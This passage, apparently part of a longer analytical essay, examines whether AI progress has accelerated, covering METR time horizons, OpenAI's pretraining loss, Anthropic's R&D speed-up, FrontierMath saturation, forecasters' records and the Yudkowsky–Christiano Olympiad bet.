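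In 2025, some forecasters attributed the faster trend to rapid growth in the computation used for reinforcement learning, and expected this growth to put time horizons less than a year ahead of the earlier trend. Horizons are now more than a year ahead, and METR still finds that they are doubling rapidly, so growth in reinforcement learning is at best part of the explanation.

### Tests and real work

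METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR also tried some tasks that need judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

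Developers have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at internal research tasks. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

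Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used data of this kind to argue that METR's trend badly overstates what AI can do at work. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measures internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters' curves did.

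OpenAI's four success rates allow a crude version of METR's calculation. If each pair lies on a logistic curve, the 50% horizon on internal tasks rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon hardly moved, from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures are well below the shortest tasks OpenAI reported. But the results suggest that Naam is right about the level and about high reliability, while growth at 50% is not much slower than METR's. METR measured a little over two hours for the best model of August 2025, so performance on real work may lag performance on the tests by about 14 months.

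A lag of that kind is not evidence of a jump. The horizon got 13 months ahead of the old trend over many releases, while AI Impacts counts a discontinuity as substantial only if a single advance puts progress ten years ahead. Defenders of the many-improvements and smooth-scaling views can accept the result if they extrapolate trends against effort and computation, but not if they assumed the horizon would always double every seven months. The weakness at tasks that need judgment is roughly what we would expect on the no-core view, but it may only mean that developers have not yet found a good way to reward judgment in training.

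### The bend in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, and METR plotted the losses against the models' release dates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

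Over the nine months after the breakpoint, the old line would have fallen by about 0.017, while the new one fell by about 0.117. A fall of 0.117 would have taken more than five years at the old rate, so by November OpenAI was about 4.6 years ahead of trend. If the new rate lasts until about October 2027, the lead will reach ten years, even if each new model is only a little better than the last. Because the lead keeps growing for as long as the new slope holds, this should be counted as a bend in the trend rather than as one discontinuity.

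Scaling laws implied that improvement would slow down, not speed up. If loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05) and computation grows 4.1-fold a year, loss falls by about 7% a year, and each fall is smaller than the last in absolute terms. For loss to fall seven times as fast under the same law, a developer whose effective computation had been growing fourfold a year would need it to grow about 16,000-fold a year. No company can buy chips at that rate, so something else must have changed.

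The most mundane explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog of research ideas. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI could then apply its accumulated ideas to computation it already had, in several quick steps. gw does not claim that this is true, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default hypothesis.

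The earlier figures support this. Loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 within a few months, then hardly changed for nearly three years, until GPT-5.2, so that first drop is as large as the whole fall in METR's first line. OpenAI's loss therefore never fell at a steady 0.022 a year. From GPT-3.5 to the model at about 0.76 that began to solve open mathematics problems in 2026, it fell by an average of about 0.06 a year. The recent rate is about two and a half times that.

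Part of the plateau may come from the measurement. Loss is an average per token, and GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently than GPT-4 did. If the new method needed 10% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become about 1.01 on the new scale, and later models would look better relative to it. Zvi mentions this problem. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the graph is an artifact, but he doubts it. The change in tokens can't explain why loss stayed flat from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, because it happened before that period.

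OpenAI credits long-term investment more than automation, but nine months of data fit both explanations. If OpenAI is using up a backlog, loss should go back to falling at something like its old long-run rate once the backlog is gone, whereas if AI is doing more and more of the research, the steep fall should continue or steepen.

Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's own test text, using the same tokens, which is close to the loss of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Having one rival this close behind makes it harder to argue that OpenAI found a secret. It is some evidence for the many-improvements view over the simple-core view, although Microsoft also has unusually good access to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's results fit the smooth-scaling view less well, because anyone who extrapolated its loss from the plateau would have been badly wrong within a year.

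Even a correct forecast of pretraining loss would have missed much of the progress in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released about a year later. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 149 on a broad capability index. Loss trends will also become harder to extrapolate, because no model can reach a loss of zero and nobody knows the minimum. If it is 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed nearly half of the reducible loss. Progress will look slower as models approach the minimum, although OpenAI expects each small reduction in loss to bring a larger gain in ability.

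### Broad indices

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024, and by about 15 points a year afterwards.

A second break seems to have followed. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computation did not cause the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, but considers that share very uncertain.

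Outsiders have argued about whether the graph contains a jump. The public models alone are consistent with a single large step at Mythos, Anthropic's biggest family of models, and progress at the old pace otherwise. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models METR included rule out that explanation. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. Mythos was larger than the models before it, so a jump there might reflect size more than any new idea.

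The evidence is weaker than the attention it received suggests. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also warns that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The second warning also matters for OpenAI's loss, because an acceleration looks larger when it follows a period of slow growth.

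| Metric | Earlier rate | Recent rate | Lead over the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | 13 months, 20 months after the forecast |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 0.022 a year | 0.156 a year | 4.6 years, nine months after the bend |
| Anthropic's index | About 15 points a year | About 29 points a year | 11 months, a year after the bend |

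The loss looks like the outlier mostly because OpenAI's earlier trend was so flat. Against the long-run average of 0.06 a year, the same nine months put the company about 14 months ahead. This somewhat understates the lead, because the average includes the steep stretch. All three metrics are consistent with AI arriving roughly a year earlier than a straightforward extrapolation would have predicted.

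The two breaks came 18 months apart, and each nearly doubled the rate. They are weak grounds for forecasting a third in spring 2027, because two breaks hardly make a trend and these come from different indices. On the simple-core view, the break that matters would be much larger than either.

### A score that runs out of room

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

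Steady progress can easily produce an apparent leap like that. The odds of a right answer went from about 1 to 19 to about 41 to 1, a factor of more than 700 in 14 months. If the odds had grown by the same percentage every month, the score would have been 26% after four months, 59% after seven and 86% after ten. The score would have risen by less than 3 points in the first month, about 12 a month near the middle and about 1 in the last. A straight line through the first few months or the last few would have given a badly wrong forecast.

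The test had about fifty problems at its launch, so each was worth about two points, and differences between scores near the top mean very little. Even a model ten times better than GPT-6 Astra could score at most 2.4 points higher. Epoch AI's result therefore can't support any of the four views on whether progress is continuous over the others. It is evidence against the view that research-level mathematics would need a different kind of system, since general models solved such problems.

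### How forecasters did

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders expected slightly too much.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they reached $100 billion in July. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would be about $160 billion by December, and the forecast would be more than 40% too low. Todd had been more bullish than most and expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

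People close to the field also underestimated how much AI would speed up its own development. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi, and METR's staff had not expected a substantial one. In October, METR's central estimate was about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

These errors are not independent, because most forecasters started from the same published trends, and those trends all accelerated at about the same time. A hundred forecasts that were too low are therefore not a hundred separate pieces of evidence. A period of acceleration also makes whoever was most optimistic look skilful. Company leaders did best on Todd's count, but they would have expected fast progress in any year, and they have an interest in predicting it.

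Some forecasters have now changed their predictions a great deal. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, who believes that an intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all". Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The word "naively" matters because extrapolating an acceleration assumes that progress will keep speeding up. METR saw no major obstacle to that over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident and had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during its work.

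Most of the forecasters Todd scored, then, extended a trend whose inputs were changing, which is an easy error to make under the many-improvements and smooth-scaling views. There is no comparable record for the simple-core view because its defenders mostly decline to give dates, which makes their view less useful even if they are right that trends break.

### The Olympiad wager

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on the terms of one dated prediction, which Christiano wrote up in February 2022 after a discussion the previous November. The question was whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad could win a gold medal under the contest's time limits. The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students try to solve six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. Christiano put the chance of a gold medal at less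 than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. Christiano also gave a less than 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem under the same conditions.

They staked no money. Christiano wrote that if the event happened, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit for having given it twice the probability Christiano did. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable would then favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1.

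At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, but they took up to three days on some problems, and people had first translated the problems into a formal language. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, the minimum for gold. They read the problems in ordinary language and wrote ordinary proofs within the time limit. Neither solved the sixth and hardest problem, so Christiano's other forecast held up.

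Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on how much engineering effort people chose to put in than on gradual scaling. It would also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. By these numbers, he should have moved towards Yudkowsky's view.

The way AI reached gold is less favourable to Yudkowsky. AI was one point short in 2024 and won gold in 2025, which is not a leap, and two companies did it in the same week. The bet was about how fast AI would improve, so Yudkowsky could win it through a fast continuous trend as easily as through a jump. The details support the smooth-scaling view most, because the 2025 winners were language models with more reasoning training, while the 2024 formal system was a specialised tool of the kind the no-core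 view favours.

Both men were well ahead of the consensus. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI an average 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and specialists in the field gave it 8.6%. If Christiano's real figure was close to 8%, it was about the same as the specialists' and more than three times the superforecasters'.
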